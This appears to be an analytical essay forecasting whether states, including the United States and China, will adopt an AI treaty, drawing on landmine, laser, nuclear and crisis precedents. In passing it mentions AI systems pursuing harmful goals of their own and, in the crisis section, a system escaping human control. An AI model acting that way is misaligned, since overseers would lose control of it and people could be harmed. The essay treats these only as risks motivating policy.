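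### A forecast for a campaign launched in 2025

The red-lines appeal is the closest thing to the launch of a campaign for an AI treaty, although its signatories are more loosely organized than the coalitions against landmines or nuclear weapons. If the campaign is counted as starting in September 2025, the nine-case estimate is 22% for September 2030 (95% interval 6% to 55%) and 44% for September 2035 (19% to 73%).

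These figures include treaties that the United States and China reject. The chance of a treaty that all three great powers join is one in nine, or 11%, with an interval from 2% to more than 40%. For a ten-year forecast, 11% is high, because none of the nine campaigns had all three bound within ten years. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers nine years after the first proposal, but the United States was not bound until 13 years after adoption. The protocol on explosive remnants of war bound all three in about ten years, but it bans no weapon.

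The forecast also depends on the start date chosen for the campaign. One could count from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models. One could also say that no real coalition exists yet and that one might launch in 2027.

| Start of the clock | Treaty by September 2030 | Treaty by September 2035 |
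|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | 22% | 56% |
| September 2025, red-lines appeal | 22% | 44% |
| September 2027, a future coalition | 0% | 22% |
| No start date, constant 4.2% a year from December 2026 | 15% | 31% |

The zero means only that none of the nine campaigns won within three years. The nuclear treaty took 10.2 years, so moving the second deadline from September to December 2035 would raise the estimate for the red-lines appeal from 44% to 56%. The last row avoids jumps like this because it uses the constant annual rate.

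An AI forecast for 2035 should probably be somewhat lower than 44%, because neither of the two campaigns launched after 2007 has won a treaty. The lack of a sponsor government is no reason to lower it further yet, since none of the successful campaigns had a sponsor with a deadline outside a consensus forum before its third year.

### Guest's forecast and its later clock

Oliver Guest's 2023 forecast, made at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concerns an agreement to limit frontier AI development that includes both the United States and China. Governments would ban training runs likely to produce powerful systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, judging the danger by indicators such as the size of the run. They would check compliance through inspections and mechanisms built into chips, and keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement.

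He counts from what he calls a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme risks is so high that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. He assumes that political elites and the public in both countries have reached that point, and that at least ten specialists are working mainly on securing the agreement. He gives a 60% chance that the United States and its allies informally agree on what they want and, if they do, a 70% chance that serious talks with China follow, which makes the chance of both about 40%. By serious talks he means ones that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first.

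To estimate how long the talks would take, Guest averaged five sets of past agreements, giving each a weight:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
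| Security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. He shortened this to four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. He thought their urgency would outweigh the difficulty of verifying limits on AI and the decline in new agreements since the Cold War.

The inspection agreements raise the weighted average a good deal; without them it is 3.3 years. They also cover a different period, from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement began. All five sets leave out proposals that failed, as does Simonelli's data, the source of the last two sets. Guest tries to account for failure separately, with his 40% figure.

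If Guest's four years is the median and the range follows the roughly lognormal shape he had in mind, about 70% of serious talks would finish within five years of the alarm and nearly all within ten. Multiplying these shares by his 40% gives a 28% chance of a signed agreement within five years and 39% within ten. These figures are close to the 22% and 44% from the humanitarian campaigns, but they describe a much harder agreement. Guest is far more optimistic than the one-in-nine figure, which is the fair comparison.

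Most of the gap comes from Guest's assumption that the alarm has already happened. If it came in September 2028, his figures would give about a 36% chance of an agreement by September 2035. If the alarm had only a 30% chance of coming by September 2028, the overall chance would be about 11%, or one in nine. Anyone using his forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely the alarm is.

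At the end of 2026, the American and Chinese leaders are discussing the dangers of AI, and the heads of several AI labs have asked for a slowdown. But Trump's refusal to allow strong regulation suggests that drastic measures are not yet possible in Washington. If the alarm did come in September 2026, Guest's central estimate for an agreement would be 2030, with a range of 2028 to 2034.

Guest also considered a treaty led by other countries, the route the landmine campaign took. He thought it unpromising because nothing would compel the United States and China to join if they saw no benefit. He acknowledged that supporters of the nuclear ban have more faith that stigma can influence such countries. So far, none of the great powers has joined the treaties made this way.

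### What carries over from the humanitarian campaigns

An agreement that requires both the United States and China faces the same obstacle as a proposal in the CCW, because either country can veto it. Wilkinson and colleagues see little reason for either to give way at present. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses, so it gains little from an international limit. China would not accept rules that gave outsiders access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

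Willing states could go ahead without the United States and China, as they did on landmines, but they would need a sponsor, and that sponsor would have more to lose than Canada or Norway, which gave up weapons they hardly needed. The countries that might sponsor an AI treaty want access to American or Chinese technology and investment. Wilkinson and colleagues think this has already made them less willing to adopt strict rules, citing Britain's choice to put innovation ahead of regulation.

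A treaty among the remaining states could still set rules for how AI is used on their territory, but it would not reach the leading laboratories, most of which are in the United States and China. Supporters would have to rely on stigma to influence governments outside the treaty, and stigma has worked best against weapons that armies could do without. Governments racing to build superintelligence see it as a decisive advantage and fear a rival getting it first, so in that respect it resembles nuclear weapons more than blinding lasers.

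The protocol banning blinding lasers required armies to give up little, which suggests that the great powers might accept AI limits that are similarly undemanding. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would be one such limit, since few commanders want to hand over that decision. A cap on AI training would require these countries to give up a great deal.

### Nuclear arms control as a rival precedent

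The humanitarian record may be the wrong guide for an agreement between the major AI powers. Few countries can build frontier systems, so an agreement on training them needs far fewer participants than a ban on a weapon that dozens of armies hold. If the United States and China both wanted a limit, they would not need a coalition of NGOs or fifty ratifications. Guest adds that it might be enough for only one of the two governments to be alarmed, because it could offer the other something in return for agreeing.

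Fear can also speed up talks. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating one in 1958 without success. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial test ban that August, ten months after the crisis. Measured from Nehru's appeal, the ban took more than nine years, about as long as the protocol on blinding lasers. Even in this case, most of the time passed before the powers wanted an agreement, and a forecaster who counts only from the crisis omits those years.

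The negotiators finished quickly in 1963 partly because they left out the hardest subject, underground nuclear tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections. The treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused to join.

Verification delayed later agreements much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

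Humanitarian treaties avoided the problem of verification by relying on annual reports and on NGOs to expose violators. That would probably not satisfy two governments that each expect the other to cheat on a limit to AI training. Large training runs need many chips in large data centres, which inspectors could count, and Guest thought that developing ways to monitor computing power was the most useful preparation for an agreement. Until such methods exist, the difficulty of verification is a reason to expect AI talks to be slower than the landmine talks.

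Nuclear arms control has had failures too. In 1996 India blocked a comprehensive test ban in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it, but thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Four of the five sets that Guest averaged measure time only until signature, so they leave out this kind of delay.

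The balance between the United States and China also differs from that between the Cold War rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal arsenals when they first capped their missiles in 1972. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. A government that thinks it is ahead gives up more by accepting a limit, and one that is behind may not want to freeze the gap. Ng (2026) reported from the summit, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that chips are also one of the main disputes between the United States and China.

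The nuclear precedent therefore suggests that talks would speed up once both powers are frightened, but it gives little reason to expect a limit on frontier development before then. It does give some reason to expect the most modest step, a channel for warnings, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis.

### Agreement after a crisis

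Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may not accept serious limits on AI until a crisis makes doing nothing a worse option than accepting them. Their examples are a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, the misuse of autonomous weapons, and a system that escapes human control. Such a shock can briefly weaken vetoes. They think a lasting agreement then depends on how leaders describe the event, whether anyone's authority to act is accepted, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main governments' interests align.

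Chernobyl is the best precedent for forecasts that a crisis would speed up an AI agreement. Within five months of the reactor explosion in April 1986, states had adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on warning other countries of an accident and the other on helping countries respond to one. They adopted a convention on how governments keep their own power stations safe only in 1994. An AI crisis might likewise lead the United States and China to make their incident channel legally binding long before states agreed to limit training.

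The other crises they examine led to less binding law:

- **The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008** produced a new international supervisory board and tougher standards for banks, but these are not treaties. Poorer countries had little say in them.
- **WannaCry**, a cyberattack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its own response to such attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible.
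- **COVID-19** led governments to act separately, often against expert advice. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after it had declared an emergency.

Only one of the four crises led to a treaty within a year. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their main cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so one in four is not a success rate. They acknowledge that many crises change nothing. Crises also had mixed effects on the humanitarian campaigns. The war in Lebanon probably brought the cluster munition ban forward, but severe harm from explosive weapons and white phosphorus did not produce new law.

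The kind of crisis matters as well. The paper argues that a shock that hurts all the major powers equally, as the banking collapse did, offers the best prospects for an agreement. An attack that one power blamed on another's AI might instead make them race harder.

One proposal is for governments to prepare treaty texts and agree on red lines before a crisis. The landmine talks, which had Austria's draft from the start, support this proposal, but a ready text shortens only the last stage of a campaign.

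### Wording the question

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus settle questions on their exact wording, which for AI agreements can matter more than the choice of base rate. A question about whether states will adopt a binding international treaty on AI was settled in May 2024, when the Council of Europe adopted its convention. A question about whether the United States and China will reach any agreement on AI was arguably settled in September 2026. A question that requires both countries to ratify a verified limit on training would probably stay open for many years.

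A useful forecasting question would specify the type of rule, the states that must take part, and whether the agreement counts from adoption, signature or entry into force. The relevant record depends on those choices. The share of campaigns that won a treaty within ten years suits a ban among willing states. The one-in-nine figure suits a treaty that the great powers also accept, and Guest's estimate suits a limit between the United States and China after an alarm.

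### Events that should change a forecast

Some events would justify a large change in a forecast, while others that attract more attention would justify almost none. The table treats a treaty among willing states separately from an agreement that binds the United States and China, because the same event can affect them differently.

| Event | Treaty among willing states | Agreement binding the United States and China |
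|---|---|---|
| A government offers to host treaty talks with a deadline and no veto | Raise sharply | Little change |
| The General Assembly votes for a negotiating conference with dates | Raise sharply | Little change |
| Either power halts an AI programme that a proposed rule would forbid | Raise | Raise sharply |
| Scientists from both countries test a way to verify limits on training | Little change | Raise |
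| Trump and Xi put their "minimum guardrails" in writing and define them | Little change | Raise |
| One side uses the incident channel and the other responds | Little change | Raise slightly |
| The dialogue stops meeting, or chip controls become a condition for it | Little change | Lower |
| Armies come to depend on the systems a rule would forbid | Lower | Lower sharply |
| More signatures, polls or General Assembly resolutions without a date | Little change | Little change |

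The first two rows are based on the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear cases, in which a text followed within about eighteen months. The third is based on the laser protocol, where the Pentagon renounced blinding weapons six weeks before states adopted the ban, so this signal may also come late in the process.

Several of these tests will come soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could write down what they agreed in Shenzhen. The red-lines deadline is the end of December. Missing it should lower a forecast only slightly, because the campaign on autonomous weapons also missed a 2026 deadline and most campaigns have no treaty after fifteen months. The forecast should change more if a government responds by offering to host negotiations, which would sharply raise the chance of a treaty among willing states. If campaigners only set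 a later date, the forecast should stay near the base rate.

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons end in 2028 and will give evidence on both kinds of agreement. If the United States and Russia accept a binding protocol, that would show that great powers will limit an AI technology their armies want, which none of the nine cases has shown. If the talks fail and no government offers another forum, forecasts for a wider AI treaty should fall, since autonomous weapons have had far more years of campaigning and diplomatic work than a wider treaty has.
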